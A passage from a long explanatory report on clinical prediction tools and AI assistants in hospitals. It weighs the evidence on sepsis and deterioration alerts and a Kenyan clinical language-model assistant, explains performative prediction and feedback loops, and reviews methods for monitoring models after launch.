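| Mortality | 12% | 14.5% |

Mortality is 2.5 points lower after a quick response, although the alert saved nobody.

In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams replies that the team tried to control for as many factors as possible, and that circumstances such as staffing had little influence on how clinicians responded. If so, staffing can't explain the result. But Adams does not address easier cases, which coded data may not identify, as the research on SEP-1 showed. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients.

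The TREWS study did not assign patients or clinicians to groups, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls it a trial. The commentary gives much of the credit for the study's results to clinicians' part in designing the tool. It contrasts TREWS with Epic's first sepsis model, but acknowledges that the two also differ in training data, prediction target and institutional support.

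### Before and after a launch

Comparing patients before and after a launch at least addresses whether they fare better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* makes this comparison for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model used at two emergency departments in San Diego. The study included 6,217 sepsis patients. COMPOSER predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead and labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from its training data. The alert goes to a nurse who opens the patient's chart. Nurses saw fewer than two alerts a month each, and they chose the reply "will notify MD immediately" in more than half of cases.

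In the five months after launch, staff completed the sepsis bundle for 53.4% of patients, five percentage points more than the researchers expected from earlier trends. Mortality was 9.5%, 1.9 points below the expected figure, which would mean 22 lives saved.

The 1.9-point reduction depends heavily on that expected figure. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model, which estimated that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. A rise was plausible because the launch was in December and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the model was based on only two earlier winters, both with large waves of COVID-19. Although the researchers adjusted for COVID-19 infections and patient numbers, mortality in an ordinary winter might still have been lower than the model estimated, even without COMPOSER.

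The two departments also recorded more sepsis patients, about 7.9 a day after the launch compared with 7.2 before it. Multiplying by the mortality rates gives about three deaths every four days in both periods, so the rate fell because the number of patients rose while deaths stayed about the same. The increase doesn't show that staff were counting milder cases, since more people may have had sepsis that winter and their illness scores were no lower than before. It does mean that the evidence of a benefit depends on comparing actual deaths with the number the statistical model predicted.

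The estimated benefit is also large relative to the change in care. A rise of five percentage points in bundle completion among 1,152 patients is about 58 additional bundles. If these saved 22 lives, they saved roughly one life for every three bundles, while the most favourable large study of SEP-1 suggested one for every 18. Patients may have benefited in ways that bundle completion doesn't capture, such as getting antibiotics sooner within the permitted time. Patients did get antibiotics faster when nurses said they would call a physician, but these were presumably the patients who looked most obviously infected, whom physicians would have treated faster anyway.

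The drop in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers had no comparison group from the same months, and they did not check whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

A much larger study has similar limits. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (2026) covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, where Epic's Deterioration Index now alerts rapid response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for risk, so part of the improvement came from patients being less ill. The rest could be due to the score, the teams or anything else that changed at those hospitals.

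### Reminders for patients who already have a diagnosis

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) describes a Massachusetts General Hospital trial of software that tracked sepsis treatment rather than predicting sepsis. The hospital already had a pop-up that asked clinicians whether a patient might have sepsis, according to ISRCTN's *Effect of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care* (2022). The trial enrolled patients whose clinician had answered yes. The new software then monitored each patient's record and paged the clinician if part of the three-hour bundle was still missing within an hour of the deadline.

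The hospital sent these pages only in alternate weeks. In the other weeks the software generated the pages but didn't send them, so the researchers could compare 670 patients whose clinicians got a reminder with 707 whose clinicians would have got one. Alternating by week isn't strictly random, but patients don't choose which week they fall ill.

| | Reminder sent | Reminder held back |
|---|---|---|
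| All bundle items ordered in time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| All bundle items delivered in time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Stopped antibiotics within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |

The reminders clearly changed what clinicians did, without an AI model or an additional nurse. Like one part of Sepsis Watch, they prompted staff about missed steps. But about 70% of these patients still did not have every order in time.

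The trial was too small to show whether reminders save lives. The true effect on mortality could plausibly be anything from a decrease of three percentage points to an increase of three, a range that includes the 1.9-point decrease claimed for COMPOSER. A visible effect was also unlikely from the start, because the reminders led to only about 38 more completed bundles. If one life is saved for every 18 completed bundles, that would be about two lives, and detecting a difference that small would have taken more than 100,000 patients in each group. Some patients probably never had sepsis, since many soon stopped antibiotics, and the reminders could not have improved their survival.

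### Randomised trials of warning systems

The 2025 review includes one randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert, in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. The significant improvements in patient outcomes in that review came from the two non-randomised studies, of COMPOSER and TREWS.

A simpler alert, tested in the SCREEN trial, has better evidence. It is based on qSOFA, a bedside score that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The trial's wards were in five Saudi hospitals. All began with the alerts hidden, and groups of wards then switched them on in random order (design summarised by Critical Care Reviews). Arabi and colleagues (2024) found that patients' adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on. In this design, most patients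 with alerts come from later months, and the pandemic began partway through the trial, so the result depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for time.

The most striking result for an AI model comes from CONCERN, which scores patients using signs of worry in nurses' charting, such as extra checks of vital signs or a withheld heart drug. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to have the score or not. In units with the score, nurses and doctors saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The icon did not interrupt their work, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

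Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the score (uncertainty range 22% to 47%). Stays were about 15 hours shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

That last figure somewhat overstates the benefit. By chance, the comparison group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. Applying the adjusted 36% reduction to the comparison group's death rate gives one fewer death for about every 300 patients.

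A more serious problem is how the trial counted deaths. Rossetti and colleagues included a death only if it was the first bad event in a patient's stay. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the analysis recorded only the transfer. A tool that sends more patients to intensive care would therefore appear to prevent some deaths that still happened after a transfer. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Per 1,000 stays, the CONCERN group had about four fewer recorded deaths and two more transfers, so even if all those additional patients had died, half of the difference in deaths would remain.

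The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any such event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss these orders sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. Counting all deaths among all admitted patients would settle both doubts. In a commentary for clinicians, Liu is enthusiastic about the trial but advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they install such a system.

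### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

An early study and a later trial have tested AI Consult, the assistant at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. In the early study, independent physicians read visit notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

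*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger test, which randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant.

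The direction changed because the two groups of clinicians saw their patients in different proportions across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the assistant saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is fairer because it accounts for differences between clinics, but it is still uncertain, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

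Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the assistant, and the odds that they would judge a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with it. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with fever got the right antibiotics or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. The assistant may have improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave. It reduced antibiotic costs by about 15 cents per patient, and the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

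There are several possible reasons why patients' health changed so little:

- About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the assistant, so it could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000.
- In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in 57%.
- Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool, and Korom and colleagues found that users learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

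The outcome also didn't capture some of the assistant's possible benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Catching such a defect might help one child a great deal without changing the number of failures within 14 days. But a trial can't measure this kind of benefit from a single story, and nobody collects stories about the defects that clinicians missed while using the tool.

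### The model, the staff or the attention?

A hospital that launches a sepsis model usually also trains staff, assigns new duties and draws attention to sepsis. Each of these changes could help patients even without the model. A study can separate their effects from the model's only to the extent that its comparison group had the same changes.

| Study | What one group had and the other lacked | What both groups had |
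|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Model, nurse alert, training and new attention to sepsis | The same two departments, in different months |
| TREWS | A quick response from a clinician | The alert |
| Paging trial | A reminder | A clinician who thought sepsis was possible |
| CONCERN | The score, and training in its use | The usual rules for calling for help |
| AI Consult trial | The assistant's comments | The same clinics and record system |

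CONCERN and the AI Consult trial come closest to isolating a model's effect, because neither added staff to act on the output. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reports that CONCERN's model stayed the same throughout. But the hospitals also held sessions with managers and staff, and distributed posters and pocket cards about the score. Doctors who had learned that nurses' charting predicts deterioration might have listened more carefully to nurses, regardless of the score.

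Accurate predictions are not enough to improve patients' outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) with 19,116 patients, in which alerts were good at identifying people who would die or need intensive care. The researchers sent the alerts to the nurse manager, and patients did no better. In a later trial, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, alerts went to a rapid response team, which can treat patients itself. In that trial, 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the alerts were hidden, though with only 571 patients the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

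Penda's early study offers some evidence that clinicians' attention to the tool matters. In the first month, clinicians who had the assistant but no coaching made 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the assistant. After coaching began, they made 13% fewer. The language model was the same in both periods, but Penda had also made the software faster, clinicians had had more practice, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The assistant's effect on choosing tests did not grow. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be another reason for its modest result.

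No study here isolates the effect of added staff. This gap matters to anyone who wants to copy Sepsis Watch, because a dedicated nurse costs money every year and might find many of the same patients with a simpler score. Sepsis Watch's results for patients are also uncertain.

### Designs that could separate them

Researchers could vary the model and the workflow independently. Suppose they randomly assign hospitals to use either a rule-based score or an AI model, and to show it either as an icon or through a call from a nurse. The two scores would flag the same number of patients a day, so that neither created more work. The results might look like this, in deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis:

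| | Rule-based score | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Icon on the patient list | 100 | 98 |
| Call from a nurse | 90 | 86 |

A hospital that went straight from the rule-based icon to an AI model with nurse calls would see 14 fewer deaths and might credit the AI. Comparing all four groups would show that nurse calls alone would have prevented ten of those deaths and the AI model alone two. Combining them would have prevented the other two, because a nurse's calls do more good when the list is better.

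Researchers could test the remaining explanations by adding more comparison groups. Some hospitals could get the same nurse hours but no score, so the nurse would walk the wards looking for sick patients. Others could get only the training and posters. Researchers would have to follow all the groups for well over five months, because the effect of reminding staff that sepsis matters may fade.

To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, such a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each of two groups, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. At the rate the two San Diego departments saw sepsis patients, enrolling enough of them would take more than nine years.

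A single hospital can still hold its model fixed and vary one part of the workflow. It could send alerts to a nurse in some weeks and to the physician in others, much as Massachusetts General alternated its pages, and measure time to antibiotics instead of deaths. Penda could coach a random half of the clinicians who have its assistant. A hospital unwilling to randomise could compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from the alert. That comparison would estimate the combined effect of the alert and the response to it, and only for borderline patients.

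A study can also isolate the effect of the advice itself. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after seeing a language model's feedback. Clinic physicians who examined and treated the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which were assisted, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The same worker wrote both plans on the same day, so staffing and training can't explain a difference between them. Because the physicians had seen the patients, better writing alone could not persuade them that a plan was better.

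## What happens when a model changes the outcomes it predicts?

Few hospitals can run trials like these. Most judge a model by their own records, which can mislead them because clinicians act on the model's output and so change some of the outcomes used to judge it. Researchers call this outcome feedback loop performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital examples to show two ways a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. A prediction is self-defeating if the response to it prevents the outcome, as when a high predicted risk of readmission leads a hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well. It is self-fulfilling if the response brings the outcome about, as when a team withdraws life-saving treatment because it expects the patient to die, and the patient then dies.

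### A good model that looks bad

Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. Without extra treatment, 200 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others would deteriorate. Clinicians give the extra treatment to every flagged patient, and it prevents half of the 200 deteriorations.

| | Alerts hidden | Clinicians act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
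| Other patients who deteriorate | 50 of 9,000 | 50 of 9,000 |
| Observed PPV | 20% | 10% |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. The tool has prevented 100 deteriorations, but the alert for each one now looks like a false alarm. A more effective treatment would lower the observed PPV further, to 2% if it prevented 90% of deteriorations.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model and changed some patients' outcomes to simulate clinicians successfully treating more of the patients it flagged. The model's AUROC fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed.

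Suppose the hospital notices the lower PPV, suspects ordinary drift and retrains the model on the past year's records. In those records, 10% of patients like the flagged ones deteriorated, so the new model puts their risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, these patients no longer trigger an alert. Clinicians stop giving them the extra treatment, and the next year 200 of them deteriorate.

The new model fitted its training data correctly, but it estimated the risk for patients whose clinicians had received an alert, and the hospital used that estimate to decide which patients needed an alert. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that clinicians usually take a score to mean the risk under ordinary care without the model. Retraining on records from after the launch changes what the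 score means without clinicians being told.

If the hospital retrains again, the records will show a 20% risk and the alerts will return. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the general problem mathematically. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the penalty for its error on record *z*. A model *θ*\* is stable if no other model fits the data it produces better:

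*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over records *z* from *D*(*θ*\*)

Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond smoothly enough to changes in the model and the penalty has a suitable shape. Care changes abruptly at an alert threshold, so the data don't respond smoothly enough there. In the example, no stable model exists because a prediction of 20% makes the true figure 10%, and a prediction of 10% makes it 20%.

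With a threshold of 8%, a prediction of 10% would still trigger treatment, so the model would be stable. But a clinician who read the score as the patient's risk without treatment would underestimate that risk by half.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also define an optimal model, which has the lowest average error on the data that results from its own use. Neither definition depends on whether patients do well. A model could predict deaths very accurately if doctors withdrew treatment from every patient it predicted would die.

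### A harmful model that looks good

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months from how fast the tumour is growing. It then treats only patients with a good chance, on the reasoning that they have enough time left to justify the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose the treatment. Yet these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do.

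Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die under the new policy, yet the model appears to have improved. With only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of two proportions: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of people who died who had fast-growing ones. Both were 60% under the old policy. Under the new one they are 75% (60 of 80) and 67% (80 of 120). The AUROC rises because withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse outlook widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

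To prove when this happens, van Amsterdam and colleagues use a deliberately simple setting. A patient has one feature *x* with two values, such as fast or slow growth. *Y* = 1 means survival, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes the patient would have with and without treatment. The old treatment policy is *π*₀(*x*), which equals 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The new policy, *π*\_f(*x*), treats a patient if the model's prediction *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *λ*. Under either policy *i*, the chance of survival is:

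*p*\_i(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = (1 − *π*\_i(*x*)) × *p*(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*) + *π*\_i(*x*) × *p*(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*)

They make three main assumptions:

- The old policy treated everyone or no one.
- The new policy treats one group and not the other.
- The proportions of the two groups stay the same after launch.

They also assume that some patients in each group survive and some die under each policy. They call a model harmful if *p*\_f(*Y* = 1 | *x*) is lower than *p*₀(*Y* = 1 | *x*) for at least one group, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC after launch is at least as high as before.

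Under these assumptions, they prove that the model is self-fulfilling whenever treatment does not reduce survival in either group. It is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that helped a group or introduces one that hurts it. The radiotherapy model is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so even excellent validation before launch can't rule out this kind of harm.

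The same mathematics shows how to interpret a change in AUROC, provided the assumptions hold and outcomes have changed at all:

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high predicted risk of a bad outcome | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high predicted risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
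| Patients with a high predicted chance of a good outcome | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted chance of a good outcome | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital could rarely use this table directly. Before a sepsis alert is introduced, for instance, clinicians are already treating some of the patients it would flag, so neither of the table's old policies applies. But the table shows that a falling AUROC is not always a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. It probably explains little of them, since a later study at the same hospital found no evidence that the model was useful before clinicians acted.

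Calibration would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model. It predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result from the difference between the two policies:

*p*\_f(*Y* = 1 | *x*) − *p*₀(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = (*π*\_f(*x*) − *π*₀(*x*)) × (*p*(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*) − *p*(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*))

A model that was well calibrated on past data stays calibrated after launch only if, for each of the two groups, either the treatment has not changed or it makes no difference to survival. The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated after launch is useless for treatment decisions.

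That conclusion goes too far. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy. The proof also relies on each group having its own score. In a real hospital, many different patients share a score, so a tool could help some and harm others without changing the average.

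The proofs show that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, but not how common they are. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found them with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also cite a real practice that fits the pattern, in which prognostic scores such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. The paper contains no patient data showing whether this has harmed anyone.

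### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital that sees its model's PPV fall from 20% to 10% can't tell from that figure whether the model is working or broken. If the laboratory had changed a test and the model had begun to flag the wrong patients, the records might also show 100 deteriorations among 1,000 flagged patients. To tell which has happened, the hospital needs to know how many of the flagged patients would have deteriorated without the extra treatment.

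The simplest source of data is patients who were flagged but not treated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a way to monitor a model using only these patients. However, clinicians choose whom to treat, so the untreated patients may be healthier than others with the same score. The method works if either of two assumptions holds.

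One assumption is that, among patients with the same score, treatment decisions are unrelated to the patient's underlying risk (*Y*₀ is independent of treatment given *f*(*x*)). Researchers can relax this by also accounting for other recorded facts that influence treatment. The other assumption allows untreated patients to be healthier than the full group with their score, but requires the gap in risk to stay constant over time. Suppose that patients with a certain score have a 20% risk without treatment, but clinicians treat the sicker ones and only 14% of the untreated deteriorate. If that 14% later rises to 22%, the hospital can infer that the untreated risk for everyone with that score has risen by eight points, without knowing that the gap is six points.

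To detect such a change, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum, an old technique from factory quality control. In its simplest form, a computer subtracts the predicted risk from each untreated patient's outcome, which is 1 for an event and 0 for none. With a predicted risk of 20%, an event adds 0.8 to the total and a patient without one subtracts 0.2. If the prediction is right, these cancel out over time. If the true risk has risen to 30%, the total grows by about 0.1 per patient, or 10 after 100 patients. Nobody knows when a change might have begun, so the method calculates the sum from every possible starting point and uses the largest:

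*C*(*t*) = the maximum over *s* ≤ *t* of |(*Y*\_s − *p*\_s) + … + (*Y*\_t − *p*\_t)|

It raises an alarm when *C*(*t*) passes a limit. To keep false alarms at a chosen rate, the researchers set this limit by simulating many sequences of patients in which nothing has changed.

The method becomes less useful as clinicians trust the model more. In one simulation, clinicians treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The alarm came much later when the model's errors were concentrated among the highest-risk patients, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the errors also affected low-risk patients. In another simulation, clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the model deteriorated. This broke the constant-gap assumption, and the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%.

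Feng and colleagues also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco through a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. The method raised an alarm in late 2020 and traced the change to around May. The cause may have been the pandemic's effect on who had surgery, or a change in how clinicians gave anti-nausea drugs. But the model had not guided these patients' care, so the replay tested only whether the method could detect drift, not whether it could cope with a feedback loop.

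### Estimating what treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues propose to keep the treated patients and estimate how many events their treatment prevented. Let *CE* be the tool's effect on the overall rate of the outcome, *P*(alert) the share of patients the model flags, and *P*(treated) the share who receive the treatment. Then:

Corrected PPV = observed PPV − *CE* / *P*(alert)

*CE* = (effect of treatment in those treated after launch × *P*(treated) after launch) − (effect in those treated before launch × *P*(treated) before launch)

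In the earlier example, nobody received the extra treatment before launch. Afterwards, 10% of all patients did, and it cut their risk by 10 percentage points. *CE* is therefore −0.10 × 0.10, or −0.01, and the corrected PPV is 0.10 + 0.01/0.10, or 20%. A similar formula restores the sensitivity to 80%.

This correction is valid only if the hospital knows how much the treatment lowers risk in these patients. Suppose the model has deteriorated to a PPV of 10% and the treatment does nothing. A hospital that still believes the treatment lowers risk by 10 points would calculate a corrected PPV of 20% and conclude that the model had not deteriorated. Estimating the treatment's effect from records requires data on every important factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing.

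The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts and scores each patient once. Many sepsis models recompute their scores throughout a hospital stay, so the method does not yet fit them. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the observed PPV was up to 65% too low, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. These results are encouraging, but they come from data generated to satisfy the method's assumptions.

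Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary prediction model may learn to associate treatment with high risk.

### Randomising alerts or treatment

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding some alerts at random. If it hid 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the example, about 20 of those 100 patients would deteriorate, which would show that the model's PPV was still about 20%. Comparing these patients with the other 900 would show how much the tool helped. Massachusetts General did something similar when it held back its sepsis reminders in alternate weeks.

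Hiding the alerts would allow about ten deteriorations that an alert would have prevented. The PPV estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 12% to 28% for 100 patients. A hospital that wanted a precise figure every month would have to hide many more alerts.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used simulations to test whether randomising speeds up the detection of errors. Their example was a readmission model, and they randomised the treatment, a follow-up appointment, rather than the alert. They weighted each patient by the inverse of the chance of receiving that treatment, so a patient with a one-in-four chance counted as four people.

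Randomising helped detect the model's errors about patients who got an appointment, but it slowed detection of errors about patients who did not. When clinicians decided for themselves, they gave fewer appointments, so ordinary records already contained many patients without one. Of the methods that accounted for the feedback loop, the fastest checked whether predictions were overconfident in any group of patients. These worked about as well without randomisation, but they still relied on the records containing every important reason for clinicians' choices.

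The simplest approach, which ignored the feedback loop, was erratic. It was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm because the launch had already lowered the observed PPV, so it would have been close to raising one even if the model had been fine.

A hospital may first want to know whether it has a feedback loop at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random, whatever the patient's features, and checking whether outcomes differ between the groups. If a fraction *a* of one group and *b* of the other have the event, they estimate that each group needs at least this many people:

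*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

For rates of 20% and 10%, *N* is 98. That is optimistic, because a test with 98 patients in each group would detect the effect only about half the time. A standard calculation gives roughly 200 per group for an 80% chance of detection. For rates of 10% and 9%, even the optimistic formula gives about 6,600. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability", where the loop exists but a study of feasible size can't detect it.

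The test can also miss a loop that helps some patients and harms others, because it compares only averages. It would be hard to justify telling doctors that randomly chosen patients are at high risk, though hiding real alerts is less objectionable. The study's medical data were breast cancer and diabetes records to which the researchers added simulated effects. Their only real example was an online fashion shop, where the position of a recommended item slightly affected whether men clicked on it.

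### Hold-out groups and the dispute over them

Unlike these methods, a hold-out group supplies ready-made data for retraining. It consists of patients, at every level of risk, for whom clinicians never receive a score. These patients can have any treatment that others can. When the model needs an update, developers train the new version only on data from this group, so its scores still estimate the risk under ordinary care.

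Chislett and colleagues defend hold-out groups, with conditions. A hospital can leave its model to go out of date, retrain it on records that the model has influenced, or keep a hold-out group, and each option may harm somebody. In the running example, a 10% hold-out group would lead to about ten preventable deteriorations a year, while retraining on the influenced records would lead to 100 in the following year. The hold-out group would do less harm overall, but those ten patients would be harmed for the benefit of everyone else, and a doctor's duty is to the individual patient.

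Asking for consent would remove part of the objection, but volunteers differ from other patients. A model trained on them may work poorly for groups that rarely volunteer, and may harm people in those groups. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random would let each doctor treat all patients alike, but people's care would then depend on where they live. Patients may also reasonably expect a doctor to use every available tool, and may lose trust if they learn that the hospital withheld one.

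Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out group is defensible depends on the model. They consider one defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that tells family doctors which patients are likely to need emergency admission within a year, because the danger is not immediate and the score is one consideration among many. They call a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are very ill and could die quickly if their sepsis is missed.

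The argument about sepsis holds only if withholding the score does harm, and there was little evidence that the score from Epic's first model helped. Chislett and colleagues argue that either a tool has proved effective, so nobody may withhold it for research, or it is no better than ordinary care, so nobody should use it. But for many tools, nobody yet knows which is true. A hospital can then justify a randomised trial, and the comparison patients could also serve as a hold-out group. Researchers have already hidden sepsis alerts on hospital wards for this purpose. It is harder to say whether a hospital may keep withholding alerts for years after a trial has shown that they save lives.

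Even a hold-out group may not show what care would be like without the model. Duke decided against randomising partly because what staff learned from Sepsis Watch would have influenced their care of other patients. After ten years with a model, a hospital may also have few clinicians who have worked without one.

### Has anyone observed the loop in a hospital?

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports two findings by Kim and colleagues from 2025. Successful models can appear to worsen when they trigger treatment, and monitoring that allows for this can prevent harmful retraining. El Arab and colleagues class work on such monitoring as methodological. They think studies of this kind can show why monitoring might fail, but not that a remedy works in live care.

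Two cases give evidence for parts of the loop. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because it had learned from records in which intensive treatment masked their risk. No AI had prompted that treatment, but a retrained model could make the same mistake about patients protected by treatment that an earlier model had prompted. In the CONCERN trial, units with the score had fewer recorded deaths. If the score caused this, it also changed the data used to check how well it predicts death.

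CONCERN also illustrates how a model's alerts can make it look more accurate than it is. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% in units with the score. If a hospital counted such transfers as deterioration, a warning that led to a transfer would count as a correct prediction, whether or not the patient needed to go. Sepsis models have the same problem when their alerts prompt the blood cultures and antibiotics that define a case. The observed PPV can therefore be too high if alerts create more recorded events than they prevent, or too low if they prevent more than they create.

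*Validation is not enough* recommends using signals that don't depend on outcomes, such as changes in a model's inputs, for early warning, then checking outcomes for confirmation. This avoids some of the delay and bias in outcome data but can't show whether patients benefit.

No published study appears to have followed a hospital model from alert to treatment to retraining to harm, but the conditions for this loop already exist. Hospitals train the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own patients, and some of those patients' clinicians presumably saw alerts from the first version. The resulting distortion is probably small because the first version seems to have had little effect, but it could be larger when a hospital replaces an effective model.

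Before it switches models, a hospital can check for this by listing the patients whom only the old model flags and counting how many of them were treated after an alert. If most were, the treatment may explain their good outcomes, and the hospital should not assume that they would have been safe without it.

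## How do hospitals monitor a model after launch, and what have they found?

Many failures after launch are simpler than a feedback loop. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, the description attached to one type of MRI scan changed, and an algorithm that maps nerve pathways stopped receiving the scans, though it was still as accurate as before. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) explain in *State of the AI* that their team noticed because the weekly count of runs fell to zero.

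### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring framework that Stanford Health Care now uses, which covers system integrity, performance and impact.

System integrity means that the software runs and receives the right data. Engineers track uptime and errors, and look for side effects when another part of the hospital's IT changes. They can often spot a fault within minutes, without waiting for patient outcomes.

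Performance monitoring checks whether the model's answers are right. This includes checking for drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter a model's accuracy. It can also cover calibration and the model's performance across patient groups. Most of these checks need patient outcomes, which may not be known for days or months.

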